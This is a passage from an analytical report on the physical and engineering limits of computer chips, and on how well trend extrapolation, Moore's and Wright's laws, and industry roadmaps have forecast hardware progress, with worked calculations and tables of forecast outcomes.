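To be reliable at room temperature, a switch needs much more energy than the Landauer minimum. Heat makes electrons jump about at random, and the chance that a jump flips a switch held in place by energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2 the chance is one half, so the switch would be useless. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has about 76 billion transistors running at about 2.2 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one opportunity to fail per cycle and the owner will accept one error a year, E has to be about 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is roughly 90 times the Landauer minimum. This is a simplified model, since real chips can correct some errors.

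#### Tunnelling through thin insulators

A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate from the channel that carries the current. Electrons can tunnel through this layer even when they lack the energy to get over it. The probability of tunneling is roughly e^(−2κd), where d is the thickness and κ depends on the material. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, 2κ is about 12 per nanometer. Thinning the layer by 0.2 nanometers, less than the width of a typical molecule, therefore increases the tunneling current about tenfold.

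Markov puts the layer at about half a nanometer thick, or several atoms, in the 22 nm generation. At that thickness, a few missing atoms can change how a transistor behaves, and no two transistors are quite alike.

#### Removing heat

The power a circuit uses to switch is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Dennard scaling therefore depended on voltages continuing to fall, but Markov reports that they had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. A chip using 100 watts over a few square centimeters gives off several times as much heat per unit area as a kitchen hotplate. In 2004 Intel canceled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling.

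Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores at half the speed and 70% of the voltage use 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49 times the power of one fast core. They do the same work if the program divides evenly between them, but many programs don't divide evenly.

#### Moving data

Thinner wires are slower because they have more resistance. Markov cites estimates that wires and the repeaters that boost their signals use 30 to 60% of a chip's energy, and he says that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips are repeaters. Distance also adds delay. At 5 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds. Light travels 6 centimeters in that time, and signals in a chip's wires are much slower.

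Moving data between the processor and separate memory chips is slower still. An article in the magazine Asterisk on hardware and AI progress says that training uses at most about 60% of the capacity of Nvidia's A100 processors, and attributes the other 40% of the time to memory. If so, infinitely fast arithmetic would make the same job only 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). The article also says that the speed of arithmetic rose 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which memory chips deliver data rose 30-fold. Memory would still be well behind if arithmetic had sped up only about 1,000-fold, which is what the article's statement elsewhere that the arithmetic speed of graphics processors doubles about every two years would imply.

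### Limits that engineers got around

The best-documented failure concerns lithography. A lens can focus light of wavelength λ to a spot no smaller than about λ/(2NA), where NA measures how steeply the lens brings the light together. Modern lenses reach an NA of about 1.4. Chipmakers for years used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, for which the smallest spot is 193/2.8, or about 69 nanometers. By this reasoning, they should not have been able to print transistors with 65-nanometer features using those lasers.

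Chipmakers used the same light for the 45 nm to 22 nm generations, and Markov says they had recently extended it to 14 nm. Those names suggest smaller features than the chips actually had, but the 26-nanometer gates of Intel's 22 nm generation were still well under half the supposed minimum. Engineers lit the mask (the stencil for the pattern) from an angle and used software to distort its shapes so that the blurred image came out right. They could also split a dense pattern between several exposures.

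The 26-nanometer gates are about a seventh of the wavelength of the light used to print them, so Asterisk's unqualified claim that nobody can print features much smaller than the wavelength is wrong as a general rule.

The table sets this case beside four others. The first four rows draw on Markov and the last on Asterisk.

| Stated limit | What happened | Where the reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|
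| 193-nanometer light can't print features below about 69 nanometers | Chipmakers used it for several later generations, with gates as short as 26 nanometers | The optics was right. People had assumed a mask that resembled the image |
| 1995: wires, more than transistors, will limit fast chips | Wires did cause most of the delay after 2000, and chipmakers added up to 16 layers of them | The physics was right, and the limit slowed progress without stopping it |
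| 1999: designs scale only up to blocks of about 50,000 cells (small groups of gates), because of long wires | By 2010 software that placed the parts had made the separation into blocks less important | An engineering assumption about design software |
| The gate's insulator can't get thinner than several atoms | Chipmakers adopted fins, which allow a thicker insulator | The physics was right. People had assumed a flat transistor |
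| 2015: heat sets the shortest silicon gate at 4 to 5 nanometers, probably reached by 2030 | Still open. A team at Tsinghua University claims a 0.34-nanometer transistor made of other materials | Nothing has failed yet, but the limit depends on the material |

In each of these cases, the prediction failed because of an assumption about the machine, not an error in the physics. It helps to look for such assumptions in new claims of this kind, because they are often unstated. For example, it may be true that silicon gates can't work below 4 nanometers, but extending that limit to all transistors assumes that it holds for every material anyone will ever try.

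The table probably makes limits look weaker than they are, since people enjoy retelling stories about experts who wrongly called something impossible. The limit set by heat mostly held. The clock speed of the fastest desktop chips rose from just under 4 gigahertz in 2004 to 5.8 gigahertz in 2022, or about 2% a year, and roadmap forecasts of 10 gigahertz failed. Someone who warned in 2000 that heat would soon stop the rise in clock speed would have been nearly right, but wrong to conclude that computers would stop getting faster.

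### Why many limits are loose

Markov calls a limit "tight" if real machines can get close to it and "loose" if something else stops them first. He finds that tight limits are rare, because engineers can often get around limits on a particular technology, and limits derived from basic physics are usually too far away to matter.

Estimates of how long Moore's law could last show how loose physical limits can be. Markov cites two calculations from basic constants, such as the speed of light, that put its remaining life at 150 and 600 years. The industry's roadmap, which accounted for engineering and cost, put it at 10 to 20. With a doubling every two years, 150 years of growth would multiply performance by 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², so even the lower of the two physical estimates is too distant to help anyone plan a factory.

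A limit can be loose because it applies to a part of the machine that isn't the bottleneck. Landauer's principle concerns erasing bits, but a chip spends much of its energy sending signals along wires. A limit can also be loose because it describes the worst case when engineers only need to handle the average one. Computer scientists have shown that some problems are very hard in general, but programs often solve the versions that come up in practice. Markov also argues that a useful limit should allow for design improvements that people haven't made yet, which is hard to do for the reasons Popper and MacIntyre gave.

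The one reasonably tight limit Markov finds is a result from 1988 by Fisher on parallel computing. It assumes that processors fill a flat surface or a solid block and that signals travel at a finite speed. In t steps, a signal can reach at most about t² processors on a surface, or t³ in a block. Each of them can do at most t steps of work, so the total work T is at most about t³ or t⁴. Turned around, a job that takes T steps on one processor takes at least about

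- T^(1/3) steps on a flat chip;
- T^(1/4) steps on a chip stacked in three dimensions.

A job of 10¹² steps would therefore need at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 on a stacked one, ignoring constant factors. The result holds for any kind of switch, including ones nobody has invented, as long as signals take time to travel. It also suggests that stacking, which many engineers expect to follow the shrinking of transistors, will increase density more than speed. Markov notes that even the speedup from T^(1/3) to T^(1/4) would need an unlimited number of layers, while practical chips had two or three.

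### How much room is left

The figures above allow a rough estimate of how far energy use could still fall. The RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. Dividing that by 76 billion transistors and 2.2 billion cycles a second gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per cycle, including the energy used by the wires. That is about 950 times the Landauer minimum but only about ten times the minimum for reliable switching. Since most transistors don't switch in every cycle, each actual switch uses more than this average. If a tenth of them do, the energy per switch could fall about 100-fold before reaching the minimum for reliable switching.

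Estimates based on voltage are similar. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of the usual level. Energy use is proportional to the square of voltage, so reaching that limit would cut it by a factor of 25. He adds that circuits running near or below the voltage at which transistors turn on may use 100 times less energy, though they are slower. Together, these estimates suggest that conventional switches could become between 10 and 100 times more energy-efficient, but their agreement is only mild support because they all rest partly on the same physics.

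Computing as a whole may have more room to improve than transistors do, because designers can use fewer switches for each useful result. Markov cites special-purpose chips that sped up the simulation of biological molecules 100-fold and improved the energy efficiency of video decoding 500-fold. Most of Nvidia's 1,000-fold gain in inference speed also came from sources other than manufacturing. No law of physics sets the number of switches a useful result needs, so nobody can derive a ceiling on this kind of gain from the properties of a transistor. However, special-purpose chips are expensive to design and often can't run new algorithms.

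Asterisk gives wider estimates. It expects stacking and new packaging to raise transistor density at least 10-fold by 2030, and special-purpose designs to increase speed by up to 10-fold. Switches that aren't transistors, such as optical ones, might bring gains of 5-fold to 1,000-fold or might never work. These are informed guesses, and some of the article's arithmetic is unreliable. The article describes growth from about one teraflop (10¹² operations a second) to hundreds of exaflops (over 10²⁰) as five orders of magnitude, when it is eight.

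### From a ceiling to a date

To turn a ceiling into a date, a forecaster also needs a rate. If a measure can still improve by a factor H and doubles every D years, it reaches the ceiling after

D × log₂(H) years.

With H = 10, that is about 7 years if the measure doubles every two years and 10 years if it doubles every three. With H = 100, it is 13 or 20 years. Because the time depends on the logarithm of H, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only 7 to 10 years. Even the Landauer minimum, which no ordinary switch can reach, would put the end only about 20 to 30 years after 2022 if H is 950.

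The formula gives the latest date until which a single measure can keep improving at a constant rate. Progress can end much sooner if rising costs or another bottleneck stops it. It can also slow near the ceiling and take longer to get there, as clock speed did.

People sometimes present a trend as a limit. An Asterisk article calculates that unless training spends far more time on memory, the compute in a training run can grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. These figures nearly match what past growth in memory speed would give. Memory speed rose 30-fold in 20 years, or 18.5% a year, which comes to 3.3-fold in 7 years and 18-fold in 17. The limit is therefore an extrapolation, and it holds only if memory keeps improving at its old rate and programs keep using it in the same way. The article suggests that under this limit, GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released a model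 of that name in August 2025, but this is weak evidence against the calculation because the name doesn't show how much compute the model took. The article also lists ways to relax the limit, including an algorithm that tripled GPT-2's training speed by using memory less often.

A well-founded limit can still rule things out. Landauer's principle, for example, rules out ordinary room-temperature switches that use a hundred-thousandth of today's energy. A limit can also show which technique will fail next, which helps engineers decide what to work on. But a claim that all progress in computing will stop by a certain year also assumes that nobody will find a way around the obstacle. That is a prediction about future knowledge, so Popper's objection applies to it more directly than to Moore's forecast of a number.

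## Back-tests of trend extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend works only if the rate of invention stays fairly steady, and old records can show whether it usually does. In a back-test, researchers apply a forecasting rule to only the data that existed in some past year, then compare the forecast with what happened next. Because the rule is mechanical, nobody can misremember its forecast as better than it was, but hindsight can still affect which rules and records people choose to test.

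### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, back-tested one simple rule on the costs of 53 technologies. They treat Moore's law as a statement about the cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of that cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise.

The drift, μ, is negative when costs fall, and the noise has a standard deviation of K. A fixed change in the logarithm of cost is a fixed percentage change in cost, so a drift of −0.50 means costs fall 39% a year (e^−0.5 = 0.61).

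The more traditional method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it. A forecaster who does this treats a bad year as a temporary departure and expects the technology to catch up. A forecaster who uses a random walk starts from the latest cost and expects progress to resume at the old pace, without making up the lost ground. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

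Deriving the expected size of the forecast error takes four steps. Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead.

1. She estimates the drift as the average of the m changes. If the noise in each year is independent, this average has a variance of K²/m.
2. Her forecast is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. Any mistake in the drift is therefore multiplied by τ, which contributes τ²K²/m to the variance of the error.
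3. During the τ years, τ new random shocks add up, and they contribute τK².
4. The past shocks and the future ones are independent, so the two variances add. The total is K²(τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from random future changes, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the drift. The two are equal when she forecasts as far ahead as her data go back, and beyond that point most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30 with 5 past changes and 10 + 6.25 = 16.25 with 16, so the longer record nearly halves the variance.

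She also has to estimate K from the same changes, and a few years with little variation can make a technology look steadier than it is. This multiplies the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for m = 5 but raises it by only 15% for m = 16.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a public database started at the Santa Fe Institute. The records cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is a very small sample, but they chose it because it allowed so many forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool errors from technologies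 as different as beer and transistors.

The squared errors grew with the forecasting horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. In their extended model, each year's noise includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. θ averaged about 0.25 when they measured it on the individual technologies, but they needed a θ of 0.63 to reproduce the forecast errors.

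They checked these values by simulating thousands of artificial data sets as short and patchy as the real one and running the same procedure on them. The spread of real forecast errors was compatible with θ = 0.63 but not with 0.25, and independent noise fit much worse than either. The good fit at 0.63 is partly built in, because they chose that value to match the errors. But a single value had to match the errors at 20 different horizons, which no value was guaranteed to do.

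Trend breaks might explain part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.63, since a forecaster who extrapolates through a break makes larger errors than noise alone would cause. Farmer and Lafond say there are several clear breaks in their data, but they did not model them, so the errors they report include any error the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast".

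The best support for that conclusion comes from varying the amount of past data used in the forecasts. Errors shrank as the number of past changes rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if the drift were constant. If trends often broke, forecasters would have done better using only recent data. Fewer than a third of the records were long enough to go beyond 16 changes. Farmer and Lafond also note that errors can grow faster with the horizon than their formula allows if the drift itself wanders, but they saw no strong sign of this.

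At long horizons, costs fell slightly less than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could be due to chance. Beyond that, there is some evidence of a real bias, though it comes from fewer technologies. If exponential trends tend to slow down eventually, they would produce this kind of bias.

### Results for computing hardware

Four of the 53 technologies are computing hardware or close to it: transistors, DRAM (a computer's main memory), hard disks and laser diodes. The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates of their yearly progress and noise. The last two columns show the error formula applied to a ten-year forecast based on 16 past changes, assuming independent noise. The range covers one standard deviation either way.

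| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | K | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 | 150-fold | 60 to 390 |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 0.38 | 90-fold | 20 to 420 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 0.32 | 330-fold | 90 to 1,200 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.29 | 37-fold | 11 to 120 |

These forecasts are informative, because hardly any other product becomes even ten times cheaper in a decade, but they are also very imprecise. Autocorrelated noise would widen the ranges by 20 to 35% on a logarithmic scale.

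Hardware is much noisier than most other technologies. For chemicals, K is usually below 0.1. Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond find that K rises with the speed of progress, roughly as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost). They know of no reason to have expected this, but they suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

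A successful back-test proves less when the forecast's range is wide. Suppose the cost of DRAM began to fall at half its usual rate. After ten years it would have fallen about 9-fold instead of 90-fold, which is only 1.5 standard deviations from the forecast, so the forecast would count as a success even though the trend had broken. For transistors, the same halving would give a 12-fold fall instead of 150-fold, which is 2.6 standard deviations away and would look like a failure. The claim that breaks do not defeat forecasting therefore partly reflects error bars wide enough to include many of them.

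Even K is uncertain when the record is short. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) use nearly the same data, with one fewer year for laser diodes, and estimate K at 0.20 instead of 0.29.

### Which technologies are missing

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They judged each technology on its full record, including the years used to test the forecasts, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone who extrapolated every promising technology would have included some that later disappointed, so the published errors are probably smaller than those to expect when deciding which new technology to back.

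The database probably favors successes too. Its compilers collected records that other researchers had already published, often to illustrate falling costs. People rarely keep long price records for products that failed, such as a kind of computer memory that never sold. Lafond and colleagues say the data are likely to have a strong sample bias, and they also left out products whose output wasn't growing.

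The concern that a few unusual technologies produced the results is weaker. When Farmer and Lafond repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies, the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. But this test can't rule out survivorship bias, because the remaining technologies were all survivors too.

The test therefore supports extrapolating an established trend, such as the cost of transistors. It is much weaker evidence about whether a technology without a track record will develop such a trend. Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate the chance that one technology will overtake another. They compare solar panels, whose price was falling about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much but wasn't improving. After about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10), solar is more likely than not to be the cheaper of the two. The same method could be applied to rival kinds of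 memory chip, but only once both had several years of price data.

### Wright's law

Moore's law makes progress depend only on time, as if costs would fall whatever anyone did. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Cost is proportional to X^(−b), where X is this total, called cumulative production, and b is a constant that differs between products. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

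Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data before a given year and used it to forecast later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the choice of rule mattered much less than the technology being forecast.

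One of the six rules, which combined Moore's law with Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. It had enough adjustable parameters to fit random variation in the old data. Historians of technology run the same risk when they explain a past leap with many causes, since a detailed explanation of one leap may be useless for predicting the next.

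The near-tie between Moore and Wright has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose log cost falls by a each year and the log of cumulative production rises by r each year. Then the time needed to reach production X is ln(X)/r, apart from a constant, and the cost at that time is proportional to

e^(−a ln(X)/r) = X^(−a/r).

This is Wright's law with b = a/r, so the two laws are equivalent when production grows exponentially. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues report a = 0.498 and r = 0.582, which gives b = 0.86, close to their direct estimate of 0.85. At 0.85, each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of a transistor by about 44%.

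Production does not grow perfectly smoothly, and its ups and downs could in principle show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right. But cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year for sales has little effect on it. Lafond and colleagues show that if yearly growth in production has drift g and standard deviation σ, the growth of the cumulative total has a standard deviation of only about σ√tanh(g/2). For DRAM, σ is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.14, close to the measured 0.13. They conclude that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's on their 51 technologies because cumulative production grows so smoothly. Their test also favored Wright's law by using the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

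The two laws would give different forecasts if production changed suddenly. If chip sales surged, Wright's law would imply that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would imply no change in the rate of decline. Anyone who trusted Wright's law could then anticipate some leaps by watching orders and factory construction. The records contain too few such episodes to test this. Lafond and colleagues add that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but causation is not. Lower prices also raise sales, so the correlation may arise partly because falling costs increase production.

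Both laws assume some constant rate. Nagy and colleagues mention research suggesting that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they think Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short ones. If so, extrapolating computing progress at a constant rate for many decades would have underestimated it, even though shorter extrapolations worked well.

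### Steps and waits

Technologies may also not improve along a smooth trend. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, argue that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. Their "step and wait" model estimates the size of the jumps and the time between them. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers, and found that it predicted better than an exponential trend or the usual S-shaped curves. They also found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

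This seems to contradict Nagy and colleagues, who found exponential improvement almost everywhere. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Nagy and colleagues measured unit cost, which can change a little every year. Sood and colleagues measured the feature that mattered most to customers, such as screen resolution, which may not improve until someone launches a better product.

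If progress comes in steps, a flat period is weak evidence of a stall. Suppose performance doubles at random moments, on average once every two years. The chance of seeing no improvement for three years is then e^(−1.5), or 22%, even though the average rate has not changed. Real product launches are more regular, so the true chance is probably lower.

Sood and colleagues also complain that people use Moore's law too loosely. They write that the law is "intrinsically flexible and susceptible to hindsight bias" unless someone states the rate of improvement in advance. A tenfold improvement in five years fits a doubling every 18 months, but if the improvement is only sixfold, people can say the law meant a doubling every two years all along.

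In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues reviewed the research on extrapolation methods and found no method generally accepted as superior. They found 5,498 studies published since 1990 and kept 25, requiring each to describe its data and method clearly and to test its forecasts on data it had held back. Several of the 25 favored newer methods that combine machine learning with older techniques. Tsai and colleagues think this is promising but want more evidence. Many of the studies introduce a new method and report that it beat the old ones, so publication bias could make the new methods look better than they are.

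Only one of the 25 concerned the number of transistors on processors. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the predicted range. This is reassuring about the method but weak evidence against a slowdown. If the doubling time had lengthened from two years to four in 2014, the counts in 2018 would have been half the forecast, and a wide range could still have included them.

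Tsai and colleagues also describe a comparison of extrapolation with expert judgment for six energy technologies. The extrapolations were closer to the actual costs overall, but both methods underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond instead found that extrapolations were slightly optimistic at long horizons, so extrapolation doesn't seem to err consistently in one direction.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

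None of these papers calculates how soon a forecaster could recognize a slowdown, so the calculation below is this report's own. It uses the random-walk model and the papers' values of K for hardware.

Suppose performance per dollar has doubled every two years and now doubles only every four. Yearly growth in its logarithm drops from 0.347 to 0.173, a gap of 0.173. The forecaster has 15 years of data from before the slowdown and n years from after it, and she compares the two averages. With independent noise, the standard error of the difference is K√(1/15 + 1/n), and the gap reaches two standard errors when

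n = 1 / [(0.173/2K)² − 1/15].

For K = 0.20, this gives about 8 years. For K = 0.05, it gives less than one year, so the first yearly reading is enough. The table repeats the calculation for the four hardware series. Their costs were falling faster than a doubling every two years implies, so the last column shows how long it would take to notice that each technology's own rate of cost decline had halved.

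| Series | K | Years to notice doubling slow from two years to four | Years to notice its own rate halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth illustration | 0.05 | 1 | |
| Noisy illustration | 0.20 | 8 | |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 16 | 5 |
| Laser diodes | 0.29 | 44 | 34 |
| Hard disks | 0.32 | 150 | 7 |
| DRAM | 0.38 | never | 48 |

"Never" means that 15 earlier years are too few to establish the old rate, so no amount of later data can show that it changed. With the full 37 years of DRAM data, detecting a change would take about 41 years. For transistors, using the full record would cut the wait from 16 years to 10.

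Autocorrelation makes the wait longer, because a run of bad years is more likely to be luck. Lafond and colleagues show that it multiplies the variance of long forecasts by approximately (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), and the same factor applies to long averages. The factor is 1.5 for θ = 0.25 and 1.9 for θ = 0.63. At K = 0.20, the wait of 8 years becomes about 16 years with the lower value of θ and roughly 30 with the higher. The time needed to notice that the rate for transistors has halved rises from 5 years to 8 or 12. One reading is still enough for the smooth series. The lower value may be closer to the truth for hardware, since the separate estimates of θ for the four series run from −0.15 to 0.37, although such short records give poor estimates.

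Checking prices every month instead of every January would tell a forecaster little more about the trend, because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last points. Averaging several series helps if their noise is independent, and four equally noisy series would then halve K. But a shortage or a glut usually affects many kinds of chip at once.

A threshold of two standard errors is also lenient in that the forecaster has only an even chance of noticing when the expected gap just reaches it, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. To have an 80% chance at K = 0.20, she would have to wait about 38 years instead of 8.

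She can still say something useful about a slowdown before she is sure of it, if she gives a probability. Suppose she knows that the doubling time is either still two years or now four, and K is 0.20. After four years of slower growth, the data will typically be about 4.5 times as likely under a slowdown as under the old trend. If she started with even odds, her probability of a slowdown should rise to about 82%. If she started by thinking that only one such alarm in ten is real, it should rise to about 33%. Farmer and Lafond's finding that breaks are fairly uncommon is a reason to start with a low probability.

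A complete stop is much easier to recognize than a slowdown. If costs stopped falling, the same test would detect it in about a year for transistors and hard disks, and in three or four for laser diodes and DRAM. The time needed depends on how fast the technology was improving before, as solar power shows. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. The experts seem to have been right, since Farmer and Lafond's record of panel prices, which runs to 2013, still shows an average fall of about 10% a year since 1980. With a drift of 0.10 and a K of 0.15, even a complete stop would take about 22 years to detect when compared with 15 years of earlier data, so a few bad years would not have been enough evidence that solar progress had ended.

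Real hardware data are therefore noisy enough that a slowdown is often clear only in hindsight. This does not hold for smooth series, but a series that doubles every two years with a noise level K of 0.05 would be exceptional. By Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb, a technology improving that fast has a K of about 0.28, so a slowdown would take about 34 years to detect. Transistors are among the steadiest of their 53 technologies relative to the speed of progress, and even for transistors a halving of the rate takes 5 to 12 years to detect. Researchers have to estimate the noise in current price-performance series separately, and it might be lower if they measure the performance of chips instead of following their market prices.

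The model also can't identify when a break happened. It assumes a constant drift, so after a real slowdown the estimate catches up only as new years replace old ones in the window. The old trend takes 5 years to drop out of a 5-year window and 16 to drop out of a 16-year one. Longer windows gave the most accurate forecasts in the back-test, but a forecaster who uses one will be among the last to notice that the trend has changed.

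## Industry roadmaps and expert predictions compared with outcomes

People who forecast hardware can use anything they know, including plans that outsiders have never seen, whereas the rules in a back-test are limited to the data supplied. Anyone can now score the forecasts that specified a quantity and a year.

The table below scores 14 such forecasts. Several come from the industry's roadmaps of future chip technologies. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) quotes the American roadmap of 1994 and adds its own forecasts. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (Ungerer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) gives the schedule from the 2015 international roadmap and the plans of individual chipmakers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) reports what Gelsinger predicted in 2002, when he was Intel's chief technology officer. Node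 names are in quotation marks because they no longer correspond to a physical dimension.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore: 65,000 components on a chip | 1965 | 1975 | About 65,000, by Moore's own count | Close to zero |
| Moore: doubling time lengthens to two years | 1975 | About 1980 | It lengthened almost at once | Rate right, change up to 5 years early |
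| Bell: a $1 million computer will cost $8,000 | 1975 | 1997 | Accurate, by Bell's own account | Small |
| Roadmap: 64-gigabit memory chips | 1994 | 2010 | 32-gigabit chips in 2023 | More than 13 years late |
| Bell and Gray: a CD-sized disc holds 20 gigabytes | 1997 | 2000 | 25 gigabytes in 2006 | About 6 years late |
| Roadmap: 10 gigahertz at "45 nm" | Early 2000s | "45 nm" (2007) | 3 to 4 gigahertz | 2.5 to 3.3 times too high |
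| Gelsinger: 30 gigahertz | 2002 | 2010 | Under 4 gigahertz | About 8 times too high |
| Gelsinger: 10 billion transistors | 2002 | 2010 | Just over 5 billion on an Intel chip of 2014 | More than 4 years late |
| US study: no exascale computer on 20 megawatts by 2015 | 2008 | 2015 | First one in 2022 | Correct |
| Roadmap: "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm" | 2015 | 2019, 2021, 2024 | 2018, 2020, 2022 | 1 to 2 years early, by name |
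| Roadmap: memory chips reach 32 gigabits | 2015 | 2024 | 2023 | 1 year early |
| Intel: "7 nm" production | 2017 | First half of 2020 | Late 2023, under a new name | About 3.5 years late |
| TSMC: "5 nm" production | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | None |
| US government: an exascale computer | 2017 | 2021–2022 | 2022 | None |

People kept quoting many of these forecasts because they came true or failed badly, so the table isn't a random sample and its average error would mean little. The largest misses were all too optimistic, and all came from extending a steep trend through the early 2000s. They are not independent, since the same physical problem made both clock-speed forecasts wrong.

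### How far Moore's law moved to fit the data

Moore's 1965 forecast looks almost perfect partly because of what he counted. He plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make economically. His 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he explained in 1979 that hardly any product from those years had come close to the limit. A graph of the most complex chips on sale would have fallen below the line.

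Moore also had inside information. The last point on his 1965 graph was a product that his employer hadn't released yet, and he later said that he knew about developments a year or two before most people. When the number of components on a chip doubles every year, a lead of one or two years means knowing about chips with two to four times as many components.

In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that no longer said it showed only "complex" circuits. As a result, it appeared to show almost 20 years of unbroken growth in ordinary chips.

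The rate that Moore forecast in 1975, a doubling of transistor counts every two years, held up very well, but his forecast for 1980 was too high. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and an Intel server chip of 2014 had over 5 billion, according to *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross's 2016 survey for The Economist. That is 21 doublings in 43 years, or one every 2.04 years. Moore expected yearly doubling to slow to this rate by about 1980, but the slowdown came almost immediately. His forecast for 1980 was therefore about 2.4 times too high if he meant that the rate would fall evenly over five years, and 5.7 times too high if he meant that yearly doubling would continue until then.

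People also changed what they counted under Moore's law. By the early 1980s they were applying it mainly to memory chips, and later to processors as well. Bell and Gray's dates for memory chips, from 1 kilobit in 1972 to 64 megabits in 1996, give a doubling every 18 months. Transistors per square millimeter of memory chip doubled only about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, because part of the growth in capacity came from larger chips. People have called doubling times of 18, 24 and 26 months "Moore's law", though over 20 years these give increases of about 10,000-fold, 1,000-fold and 600-fold.

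These adjustments undermine the claim that a single law held for half a century, but they count less against Moore's own forecasts. He offered the 1965 rate for only ten years, and he announced the lower rate in 1975, before it appeared in the data.

### What the roadmaps got right

The 1994 roadmap assumed that memory chips would keep quadrupling in capacity every three years, which means doubling every 18 months. Capacity actually doubled nine times in 27 years, from 64 megabits in 1996 to 32 gigabits in 2023, or once every three years on average. The 2015 roadmap was much more accurate. It predicted that capacity would level off at 32 gigabits by 2024, because the tiny capacitors that store each bit had become very difficult to shrink. Samsung announced a 32-gigabit chip in 2023, but it is too early to tell whether capacity has leveled off.

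Experts disagree about how accurate the roadmaps were overall. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the industry tended to bring new nodes into production ahead of the roadmap's schedule. But Marc Snir, a supercomputing expert whom Cross interviewed, said in 2016 that the roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade, with promised innovations arriving years late or never. Both can be right if companies launched new node names on time while the technologies meant to support them, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, fell behind.

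Chipmakers beat the 2015 schedule if judged by process names alone, but companies choose those names, so this is weak evidence that the roadmap's technical forecasts were good. The Chip Letter notes that, by the roadmap's figures, the gates of neighboring transistors on a "5 nm" chip are 48 nanometers apart. In 2017 analysts told the trade press that TSMC's "5 nm" would probably match Intel's "7 nm". Intel responded in 2021 by renaming an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" and its 7 nm process "Intel 4".

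Forecasts that describe a technology are easier to score. Around 2016, Samsung and other makers expected to reach "5 nm" in the early 2020s, and Samsung said this might require transistors with the gate wrapped around all four sides of the channel. Samsung began making such transistors in 2022, within the forecast period, but called the generation "3 nm" instead of "5 nm".

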